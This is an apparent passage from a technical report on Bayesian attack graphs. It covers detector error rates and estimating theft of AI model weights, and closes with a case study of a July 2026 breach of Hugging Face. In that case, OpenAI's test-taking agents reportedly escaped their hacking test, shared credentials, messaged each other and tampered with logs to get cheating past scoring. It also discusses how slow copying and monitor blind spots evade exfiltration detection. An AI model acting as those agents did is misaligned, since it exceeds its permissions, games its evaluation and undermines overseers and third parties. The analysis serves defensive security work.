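If f were known to be 0.01, the corresponding figure would be 0.0001 instead of 0.000181. The larger figure lowers the likelihood ratio of the two alerts from 8,100 to about 4,475 (0.81 ÷ 0.000181). P(S) falls from 95% to 91.5%, and the chance that both alerts are false rises from 4.9% to 8.5%.

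The mean of f² is always the square of the mean plus the variance, so uncertainty about a shared f always weakens the evidence from a double alert. The discrepancy grows with the number of alerts. Three simultaneous false alarms are 3.4 times as likely as they would be if f were fixed at its average. Uncertainty about a shared t likewise weakens the evidence from repeated silence. If t is either 0.81 or 0.99, two detectors on the store both miss an intruder 1.81% of the time, compared with 1% if t were fixed at its average of 0.9.

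An analyst can add a node for the unknown rate to the graph, with an arrow to each sensor that shares it. The detectors' history then updates that node. After 30 clean days without a false alarm, the chance that f is 0.001 rises from 50% to 63%, and a lone alert on the next day gives P(S) = 22%. After 300 such days, the lower rate is almost certain, and a lone alert gives P(S) = 67%.

### Tests with deliberately wrong probabilities

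Researchers who put random errors into Bayesian networks have often found that the errors do little harm. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, used three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes. Even at the lowest of three noise levels, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds of a table entry by ten. Yet the errors only modestly lowered the probability that the networks gave to the correct diagnosis, averaged over many simulated patients.

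In these networks, a "link" is the probability that a disease produces a symptom, which corresponds roughly to t. A "leak" is the probability that the symptom appears without any of the diseases in the network, which corresponds roughly to f. Errors in the links made the networks less accurate when a disease was present but had no detectable effect on healthy cases. Errors in the leaks made them less accurate when a disease was absent. By analogy, a wrong t should mostly make intrusions harder to detect, and a wrong f should mostly raise suspicion of clean machines.

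Henrion and colleagues give two main reasons for the small effect. One is that the score is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In their example, 70% of patients have a disease. A system that always answers 70% gets the same score as one that answers 100% half the time and 40% the other half, at random. A defender could hardly treat the two as equal, because when the second system answers 100%, it is wrong 30% of the time.

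The other reason is that the correct answers were often close to 0 or 100%, where errors have little effect. With all the test results available, the networks gave the true diagnosis an average probability of 97.8%. A single alert on a weight store is much weaker evidence than a full set of laboratory tests. Henrion and colleagues warn that other kinds of network, and networks used for prediction, may be more sensitive to errors.

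Modelo-Howard, Bagchi and Lebanon ran a similar test on an attack graph in *Determining Placement of Intrusion Detectors for a Distributed Application*. They added errors of three sizes to imitate an expert, an intermediate and a naive administrator. Detection got worse as the errors grew, although they describe the Bayesian network as having some inherent resilience. They measured performance with curves of true positives against false positives, which depend only on the order in which the network ranks the cases. A network could therefore give every machine ten times the correct odds of compromise and still get a perfect curve.

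### The test by Xie and colleagues

Xie and colleagues make the stronger claim that errors in a Bayesian attack graph's tables are "not amplified" in its answers. They set many of the tables by hand, using a six-level scale with values such as 85% for "probable" and 25% for "unlikely", and they justify such a coarse scale partly by claiming that small errors don't matter.

The paper's network has a web server, a file server and a workstation. An attacker can break into the web server through a known flaw, then change files on the file server by exploiting a flaw in mountd, a program that handles requests to share a disk. The attacker can also change those files by exploiting a badly configured shared disk, which the paper calls the NFS Shell attack. If the attacker hides a harmful program among the shared files, anyone who runs it on the workstation gives the attacker control of that machine.

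One sensor is attached to an attack action node, which represents an attempt, and detects attempts with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. When a detector checks for the result of an attack, such as a changed file, an observation node is attached to the node for the actual state. The paper's sample table for an observation node has a false-positive rate of 0.15.

Xie and colleagues ran six simulations and compared the model's answers with those of a "Referee" who knew the truth. Each simulation used the same 23 events, a mixture of attacks and ordinary activity, but varied which alerts were late, missing or false. At several points they asked which machines had probably been compromised and which alerts were missing. In the first simulation, the answers for the web server were:

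| Point | Machines actually compromised | New evidence for the model | Web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Alert about an attack that failed | 83.1% |
| 2 and 3 | Web server | None | 83.1% |
| 4 | Web server, file server | None | 83.1% |
| 5 | Web server, file server | Late alert about the web server | 89.9% |
| 6 | Web server, file server | Alert about a changed file | 92.7% |
| 7 | Web server, file server | Alert about a harmful program | 97.2% |
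| 8 | All three | Alert that the program is running | 97.2% |

The model gave an 83% probability of compromise at the first point, but the attack had failed and the web server was still clean. One such case doesn't show that the model is badly calibrated, since an answer of 83% should be wrong 17% of the time. We can, however, infer a minimum prior from the 83%. An alert from a sensor with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 has a likelihood ratio of 18, so it can raise the probability that the web server is compromised to 83% only if the prior was at least 21%. A sensor with f = 0.15 would need a prior of at least 42%. With a prior of 2%, an alert with a ratio of 18 would give no more than 27%.

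The model also gave an 85% probability that a detector on one of the machines should have raised an alert, although none had arrived. Xie and colleagues count this as correctly inferring a missed alert. By the second point, the attacker had indeed broken into the web server, and the model had received no alert about it. But the model had received no new evidence since the first point, so it must have given the same probability before the break-in, when there was no successful attack to miss.

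The model's later answers were better. At the seventh point, it gave 69% to the mountd route, which was the real one, and 58% to the shared disk route, which was impossible; the vulnerability scanner had wrongly reported the disk as badly configured. The model also put the workstation at 60% before anyone had run the program, which the paper calls a weak false alarm. The 53% for the file server at the sixth point was right for a poor reason, since a legitimate user had changed the file that set off the alert.

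The other five simulations get less detail. In the second and third, alerts arrived late, and the paper describes the model's conclusions as mostly useful. The fourth added evidence that somebody had run the changed file on the workstation, which raised the workstation's probability. In the fifth, a false alert about the shared disk came before a true alert about a changed file. The model put the file server at 74.8% and the falsely reported attack at 61.2%, so the false alert still had considerable influence. In the sixth, there were no missed or false alerts, and the model did very well. Because all six simulations replay one attack on one small network, they can't show how often an answer of 83% is right.

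### Are errors amplified?

To test the effect of wrong tables, Xie and colleagues used SamIam, a program from Chan and Darwiche's group that finds how far a table entry has to change to move an answer by a given amount. They tried moving the answers by 5%, 10% and 15%, changing one entry at a time. To move the 83% answer by 5%, they had to change an entry by at least 5%, whichever entry they chose. They report that no answer changed by more than the entry did.

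The formula for a single alert gives a different picture. If the sensor hangs directly from the node in question, an error in f is amplified whenever p(1 − p) is larger than f. With the paper's two false-positive rates, this means:

| f | Multiplier at an answer of 83% | Cut in f that raises the answer by 5 points | Answers with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 1.7 points | 5.3% to 94.7% |
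| 0.15 | 0.93 | 5.0 points | 18.4% to 81.6% |

A sensor with f = 0.15 fits the reported result almost exactly, while one with f = 0.05 would contradict it. But the paper attaches the second sensor to the attempt, which weakens its effect on the web server's probability. If 85% of attempts succeed, which is the paper's figure for the easiest flaws, then a probability of 83% for the web server implies a 98% probability of an attempt, and the multiplier falls to about 0.4.

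The claim may therefore be correct for this answer, but it doesn't hold for a network where attacks are rarer. If the prior probability of an attempt were 5%, the same alert would give a 41% probability that the web server is compromised, and an error in f would be amplified by a factor of 4.2. The result seems to come from high priors and fairly noisy sensors, so it is weak evidence about Bayesian attack graphs in general. For the detector on S, with f = 0.01, an error in f is amplified whenever the answer is between about 1% and 99%.

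Changing one entry at a time also understates the problem. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that varying all the entries together would be better, but call such an analysis extremely difficult to develop. For a single alert it is easy, because the errors multiply. None of the errors in the following examples would be surprising. Doubling the f of the detector on S alone lowers P(S) after an alert from 17.8% to 9.8%. If the prior is also half the estimate and t is 0.7, P(S) is 4.0%. If instead f is half the estimate, the prior is double and t is 0.95, P(S) is 48%.

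Li, Ou and Rajagopalan's *Uncertainty and Risk Management in Cyber Situational Awareness* says that a Bayesian network for intrusion analysis should be insensitive to the exact probabilities used, because these will often come from vague judgments. The chapter also says that nobody has solved the problem of setting those probabilities. A designer can't meet the need for robustness just by choosing a good graph, since Bayes' rule makes the answer depend on f.

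### The test by Aguessy and colleagues

Aguessy and colleagues ask a different question, whether wrong parameters change the order in which the model ranks machines. They built a network of 11 virtual machines with about 100 vulnerabilities, divided by a firewall into public servers and an internal network. The attack has three steps, from the internet to machine A, from A to G, and from G to D. Six scenarios give the model different evidence about these steps:

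| Scenario | Internet to A | A to G | G to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| 2 | Alert | Silence | Silence |
| 3 | Alert | Alert | Silence |
| 4 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 5 | Alert | No sensor | Alert |
| 6 | Alert | Silence | Alert |

Scenarios 1 to 4 follow an attack as the detectors catch each step. In scenario 4, the model puts the probability of an attack above 75% for the internet and all three victims, which the paper calls high risk. In scenarios 5 and 6, the middle step produces no alert, and the probabilities are lower but still above those in scenario 2, so the model gives sensible results when an alert is missing.

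The researchers then varied each parameter over the range they considered realistic. For the two error rates this was 0 to 30%, since they regard a detection rule with more false positives than that as useless. The paper's appendix gives the effects one by one:

| Parameter | Default | Range tested | Effect on ranking | Effect on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 1% | 0–30% | None | Almost none |
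| False-positive rate | 5% | 0–30% | None | Medium decrease in scenarios 3, 4 and 5 |
| Maximum number of steps | 3 | 1–4 | None | Medium in scenarios 4, 5 and 6 |
| Attack starts from the internet | 70% | 0–100% | Only the internet's own rank | Small increase |
| Attack starts from another machine | 10% | 0–100% | Some | Medium increase |
| Attack by an unknown method | 0.1% | 0–15% | None among the machines | Small increase |
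| Attacker tries a further step | 30% | 0–100% | None | Medium, highest at about 30% |

An error of 0.2 in a parameter with a medium effect changed the probabilities by up to 0.2, while the same error in any of the other parameters changed the probabilities by up to 0.02. Aguessy and colleagues call the stable rankings a comforting result.

Almost all the effect of the false-positive rate came between 0 and 5%, and it was stronger when more sensors had raised alerts. Both findings agree with the formula, in which the multiplier is largest for small f and each further alert adds another factor of f. They are less reassuring for a defender with good detectors, whose real rates are likely to be in that range. A shift of 0.2 could also easily move a machine from one of the paper's four risk levels to the next, since each level covers only 0.25.

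The tiny effect of the false-negative rate is more surprising, because a sensor on the attack path stays silent in scenario 6, and the rate should matter when a sensor is silent. This may be because the model builds a separate tree for each machine where an attack could start and reports the highest probability from any tree. If a low false-negative rate makes it unlikely that the attacker got from A to G, the tree that starts at G can still explain the last alert. The scale of the results may also hide some changes, since a rise from 0.024% to 0.12% would look like "almost no impact" on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

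The rankings would likely hold in this test because every sensor had the same false-positive rate, and the researchers changed it for all of them at once. If each machine has one alert, this multiplies all the odds by the same factor and doesn't change their order. In practice, error rates differ between detectors. Suppose two weight stores have the same prior and the same t, and the analyst believes their detectors have f = 0.01 and f = 0.02. After one alert on each, the analyst calculates a 17.8% probability of compromise for the first store and 9.8% for the second. If the first detector's f is really 0.03, its store's probability drops to 6.7% and the order reverses.

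Even the same error in every detector's rates can change how machines rank when they have different numbers of alerts. Suppose one machine has a prior of 2% and one alert, and a second has a prior of 0.1% and two independent alerts. If every detector has t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the posterior is 26.9% for the first machine and 24.5% for the second. If f is 0.04 instead, the second machine ranks higher, with 33.6% against 31.5%.

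The paper also tests the model's accuracy on random networks of up to 70 machines, with 30 vulnerabilities per machine and seven-step attacks. A cut-off of 50% perfectly separated the compromised machines from the healthy ones. But according to the paper, the detectors in this test made no errors, so the test shows only that the model is accurate when the reports are correct. If 63 of the 70 machines were healthy and each had one sensor with the paper's default false-positive rate of 5%, there would be about three false alarms on average and only a 4% chance of none.

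### When a ranking is enough

An analyst deciding which machine to examine first often needs only a ranking. Multiplying all the probabilities by ten wouldn't change the best choice. Even a badly wrong f wouldn't change it, as long as f is wrong by a similar factor for every detector and the machines have similar numbers of alerts.

In some graphs, however, the ranking is stable only because the graph's structure fixes it. The example network is a single chain, so P(W) is never lower than P(C), and P(C) is never lower than P(S), whatever the detectors report and however wrong their error rates are. A study of this network would find perfectly stable rankings that were useless to anyone who wanted to know about the weights. A ranking also puts some node first even when nothing has happened, so defenders can't use it to decide whether to investigate at all.

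The absolute probability matters as soon as the defenders compare it with a cost. If the store's defenders used Hossain and Calboreanu's 21.9% threshold for P(S), for example, a lone alert at 17.8% would not be enough to justify isolating the network. Turning Bayes' rule around gives the false-positive rate at which the decision changes:

break-even f = t × prior odds ÷ threshold odds

Here the break-even value of f is 0.9 × 0.002406 ÷ 0.2804, or 0.0077. To make the decision, the defenders only need to know whether f is above or below 0.77%, and 300 clean days without a false alarm are not quite enough to establish that. If the break-even value were 5%, the same record would be more than enough. Calculating the break-even value first is an easy way to find out whether a better measurement of f is worth the effort.

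Dividing a budget among machines also requires more than a ranking. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) models a defender who first spends money on preventing break-ins and then divides the rest among machines that may need cleaning up. If no clean-up resources are already in place, the best share for each machine is proportional to √(v × p × ε). Here v is the cost of leaving the machine compromised for a unit of time, p is its posterior probability of compromise, and ε describes how much spending it takes to speed up its recovery.

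Suppose a second machine has the same v and ε as the store and a posterior of 3%. After a lone alert on S, the store ranks first whether its detector's f is 0.001, 0.01 or 0.05, but its best share of the clean-up budget is 83%, 71% or 54% respectively. P(S) drops sixteenfold across this range, but the ratio of the store's budget to the second machine's drops only fourfold because it depends on the square root of P(S).

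In the same model, the best split of money between prevention and clean-up also depends on the error rates. More should go to prevention as t rises or f falls, because accurate alerts let the defender spend the clean-up money where it is needed. The defender must choose the split before any detector reports, so a wrong estimate of f can waste money even if no alert ever arrives.

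## Estimating whether stored model weights have been reached

The example network ends at S, the node for read access to the weight store. After a suspected intrusion, an AI developer also needs to know what the intruder did with that access, since somebody who could have read the weights but didn't has done much less damage than somebody who took a copy. This calls for two more nodes after S:

- S: the intruder has gained read access to the store.
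- R: the intruder has read the weights.
- X: the intruder has copied the weights out of the developer's network.

Suppose an intruder with access has a 0.5 probability of having read the weights, and an intruder who has read them has a 0.5 probability of having also copied them out. Both figures are invented, like the rest of the network. With these figures, the priors are 0.24% for access (S), 0.12% for reading (R) and 0.06% for copying out (X).

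### Evidence of access, reading and copying

Credential use, such as a login to the store from an unfamiliar machine, is evidence about S. Bulk reads are evidence about R, but a server that runs the model for customers has to load all the weights when it starts, so large reads are normal. A large read by an account that never loads models is stronger evidence. The main evidence about X is the volume of data leaving the network, but heavy traffic is also normal. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that data centres running AI models often exchange hundreds of gigabytes a day with the outside.

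Suppose a monitor on outbound traffic has the same error rates as the detector on S, t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, and no other detector has reported. The results for one day are:

| Node | Prior | Outbound monitor silent | Outbound monitor alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, access | 0.24% | 0.19% | 5.3% |
| R, reading | 0.12% | 0.07% | 5.2% |
| X, copying out | 0.06% | 0.006% | 5.1% |

When the outbound monitor raises no alert, the probability of copying falls to a tenth of its previous value, but the probability of access, P(S), falls by less than a quarter. Three in four intruders with access have not copied anything, and they set off the monitor no more often than a network with no intruder does. Even a perfect monitor could therefore lower P(S) only to 0.18%. An alert raises all three probabilities almost equally, because nobody can copy the weights out without access.

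The difference is larger when there is already reason to worry. If the developer knows that the intruder stole the cluster credentials, P(S) starts at 40%. It falls to 34% if the outbound monitor raises no alert, and to 6.3% if the detector on the store itself raises none. A developer's report of "no sign that data left our network" is therefore useful evidence about X but very weak evidence about S.

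Assuming a single store is also a simplification. Weights sit on the servers that run the model, and there may be backups and copies in development environments. If an intruder had an independent 0.24% chance of having reached each of five copies, the chance of having reached at least one would be 1.2%. Real copies share staff and credentials, so they aren't independent, but the chance that at least one was reached is still higher than for a single copy. The developer may not have a complete list of copies. During an incident in July 2026, OpenAI had locked down the weights of one family of research models by 23 July, then identified another, little-used saved version on 29 July.

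### Copying spread over many days

An intruder may copy the weights slowly. If the outbound monitor raises an alert on each day of copying with probability d, and the days are independent, the copying escapes notice only if it escapes on every one of T days:

probability of no alert = (1 − d)ᵀ

If the monitor has a daily chance d = 0.1 of raising an alert during copying, the probability that it raises none over T = 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. If its daily false alarm rate f is 0.01, it also stays silent through 74% of clean months. The likelihood ratio of a silent month is therefore 0.042 ÷ 0.74, or 0.057, so a silent month divides the odds that somebody spent it copying the weights by about 17.

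Slower copying moves less data each day, which should lower d. Whether this helps the intruder depends on how quickly d falls. If it falls in proportion to the daily volume, the intruder gains rather little:

| Days of copying, T | Daily detection rate, d | Probability of no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 4.9% |

The last column never rises above 5.0%, however long the copying takes. But a monitor can lose sensitivity faster than this at low volumes, until d is no higher than f. If f is 0.01, the bottom row is such a case. The monitor would then almost certainly raise an alert during the 300 days, but it would be just as likely to do so if nobody were copying, so neither an alert nor its absence would be evidence either way.

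Slow copying also makes X hard to define. If X means that a complete copy has left the network, X is false until the last day of copying, although the monitor could have raised an alert on the first day. A filter that runs every day should therefore have a separate state for copying in progress, and the probability of an alert should depend on that state.

The assumption that days are independent fails most seriously when the monitor has a lasting blind spot. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it doesn't cover the route the intruder is using, and that d is otherwise 0.1. The probability of thirty silent days is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.042, or 23%. Putting the average daily rate of 0.08 into the formula gives only 8%. After 100 days the formula gives 0.02%, while the correct figure is still 20%, because further days of silence can't rule out a blind spot.

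The error can also go the other way. If a monitor adds up each account's outbound data over several months, the chance of an alert rises as the total grows, so a formula that keeps using the first day's d overstates the intruder's chance of escaping detection.

### A detector for model responses

Most outbound monitors aren't specific to weights. Rinberg and colleagues propose one that is, for the case where an intruder controls a server that runs the model and sends the weights out in the model's responses. The detector checks whether the model would have produced those responses. It doesn't cover other routes, such as stolen backups, or a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. The check runs on a separate, isolated server, so an intruder who also controlled that server could defeat it.

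The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. Neither is a rate per machine per day. If the rate applied to each response and a server sent 100,000 responses a day, there would be up to 1,000 false alarms a day at the first rate and ten at the second. At either rate, the sensor node would have to represent an unusually high number of alarms rather than a single alarm. Software bugs also set off the detector. Rinberg and colleagues count this as an advantage because it helps engineers find the bugs, but it is a drawback for a Bayesian attack graph because one faulty update could cause thousands of false alarms at once.

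There is no detection rate t for these figures. The main result is a limit on how much information can leave through the responses without detection. The researchers estimate that this limit would increase the time needed to copy a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. In a graph, the result would set a minimum for T on this one route. The tests used open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

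### A prior for weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. A widely reported breach at the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026 involved stolen credentials, source code and test data. Neither of the two companies involved has listed a developer's unreleased weights among the things taken.

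The prior could be well above zero despite this record, because a theft becomes a confirmed, public case only if the developer notices, confirms and discloses it. Copying leaves the original in place, so there may be nothing to notice. If each step has a 50% chance, only one theft in eight becomes known.

Suppose there have been fifty developer-years without a known theft, such as ten developers over five years. If every theft became known, the 95% upper limit on the annual rate per developer would be about 6%. If only one in eight became known, the limit would be about 47%, which rules out very little. The record favours an annual rate of 0.1% over one of 5% by a likelihood ratio of 12 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

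A better starting point is to ask who would try and whether they would succeed. Rinberg and colleagues summarise a five-level scale of security for model weights:

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in most of their standard operations |
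| SL5 | The top such institutions in most of their highest-priority operations |

A threat assessment would supply the chance that each type of attacker makes a serious attempt, and the security level would suggest the chance that the attempt works. The numbers below are invented, and "success" means reaching the store:

| Attacker | Serious attempt in a year | Success against SL3 | Success against SL4 |
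|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group or insider | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Leading state agency | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The probability that somebody reaches the store within a year is then about 12% at SL3 and 2.5% at SL4. Most of it comes from the state agency, the attacker that developers' public commitments help with least. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. A commitment is a goal, so an analyst should want some evidence that the developer has met it before using the corresponding column.

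These annual figures still need converting to the chance that an intruder has access on a given day. If access typically lasts 30 days, that chance is about 1.0% at SL3 and 0.2% at SL4. The SL4 figure is close to the example network's prior of 0.24%. A lone alert with a likelihood ratio of 90 would raise the probability to 48% at SL3 and 16% at SL4, a difference that could easily decide whether the developer isolates the store. The prior probability that anyone has ever reached the weights accumulates over time. At 2.5% a year, it is about 7% after three years.

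The detection rate also depends on the type of attacker. In both columns, the state agency carries out about 80% of successful intrusions. If the detector on S catches 95% of criminals but only 40% of state intruders, its average t is 0.51, and a day without an alert halves the odds of access instead of dividing them by ten. A developer who combines a prior based on state attackers with a t measured in easily detected staged attacks will therefore be far too reassured when there are no alerts.

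### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is one of the few companies to publish enough about an intrusion to show how its estimate of the scope changed. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders in the Hugging Face breach were its own AI models, which had gone looking for the answers to an internal test of hacking ability they were taking. Both companies call the intruders agents.

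Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach, in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026. The company says that it uses a language model to sort security signals, and that correlating those signals revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a second-hand summary of a later report, says that several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity, so staff didn't see the full extent of the attack while it was under way. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

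Delays in reading alerts complicate the sensor node. If a detector raises an alert on Saturday and nobody reads it until Monday, its detection rate for any decision made on Sunday is effectively zero. An investigator who later reconstructs the events can still enter the alert under Saturday's date.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes alerts from its own monitoring on three dates:

| Date | Alert | OpenAI's response at the time |
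|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | Traced it to a hacking test and decided the test could continue |
| 5 July | Failure of an internal server for software packages | Found that agents had administrator control of the server, took it offline, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the package server's credentials | Began stopping the tests, and on 20 July found the link to Hugging Face |

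The first alert was correct, but it had an apparently innocent explanation. Models taking a hacking test might be expected to scan, so on that network a scanning alert has a high false-positive rate for the node "agents have escaped the test". The second alert led to proof of a compromise and an attempt to end it, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July through a different flaw. In a filter, this is the failed eviction that Collins and colleagues allow for, and it suggests that the chance of failure should be high when the same intruders can try again the next day.

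OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and getting online in late May, but that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know how significant this was. A probability estimate can't account for such evidence unless it reaches the person making the estimate.

### How the estimate of scope changed

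| Date | Company | What the intruders had reached, as then understood |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | A limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with customer and partner data still under review |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Test solutions in Hugging Face's production database |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | Five customer datasets, apparently related to the test, and records of search queries |
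| 28 July | OpenAI | In addition, four accounts on four other companies' services |
| 26 August | OpenAI | 41 data-processing servers, administrator-level access to a connected cluster, and four private code repositories |

The investigation narrowed the answer on customer data. Hugging Face at first did not know whether customers were affected and later named five datasets, according to the summary of its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Later work widened the scope for other companies' services. The estimated number of intruders also grew, from the one or two previously assumed to about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly, according to an independent review reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

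The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, partly from the agents' own logs. Hugging Face had retrieved some of these logs from an outside machine while it was stopping the intrusion, and it then compared them with its own records. Even with this evidence, noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that a more thorough one recovered. A developer investigating its weight store may never obtain the intruder's logs, and its own logs may not be safe from tampering. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to get their cheating past the test's scoring system.

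The distinction between access, reading and copying also helps in interpreting the companies' statements. As of 16 July, Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but an intruder can read a file without changing it. According to noze, the later report used network traffic records to rule out bulk copying of one internal database.

Smaller thefts did occur, such as the private 731-megabyte file that OpenAI describes agents taking. A terabyte of weights is nearly 1,400 times as large. Even a theft spread over 200 days would require transferring 5 gigabytes a day, about seven times the size of that file. A traffic monitor could therefore miss thefts like these and still have a fair chance of detecting the theft of weights.

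The reports don't show how close the agents came to weights inside OpenAI. By 19 July, the agents had administrator control of a research cluster and tokens for a service that stores secrets. In its account of this activity, OpenAI doesn't mention weights or say whether those tokens could have opened a store that held them. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the intrusion to contain the model, so the quarantine isn't evidence of theft.

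### What a Bayesian attack graph could have used

Some of this evidence would be easy to enter. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents controlled the package server is hard evidence about one node. The logged commands that show which of Hugging Face's servers the agents controlled are also hard evidence. Each of the three alerts would set a sensor node to true.

The link that OpenAI found on 20 July is an example of evidence that needs a likelihood ratio. Its staff had recovered some Hugging Face credentials from files the agents had left on another service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. OpenAI concluded only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident, which was reasonable because agents had found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But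 Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation, which is much harder to explain by coincidence.

The error rates would be the hardest part to estimate. Neither company's account gives the rate at which these alerts occur on harmless days, so f is unknown. The case allows a very rough estimate of OpenAI's daily detection rate, d. Agents were active from 8 July, and the next alert in OpenAI's timeline came on 19 July, the twelfth day. If detection were independent and equally likely each day, the best single estimate of d would be one in twelve, or 8%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 28%. A month without alerts would be almost worthless as evidence if d were 0.2%, but would practically rule out a month of similar activity if d were 28%.

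A graph built from a vulnerability scan would also have been missing steps, because the agents used several flaws that nobody had previously reported. An analyst could only have guessed the probability of a route that relied on unknown flaws.

The agents shared credentials and techniques, so one success made the next much more likely, and agents built on the same model may also fail in the same way. The noisy-OR formula assumes that each agent succeeds or fails independently, so for 700 agents with a 0.1% chance each of completing a step, it would give a 50% chance that at least one succeeded. It is probably better to treat the agents as one intruder working from many machines, with a single success probability for the whole group.

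The published graphs of Xie, Aguessy, Modelo-Howard and their colleagues model networks other than weight stores, mostly with assumed error rates. A developer could reuse the methods, but it would need to list where its own weights are and measure t and f for the detectors around each copy.
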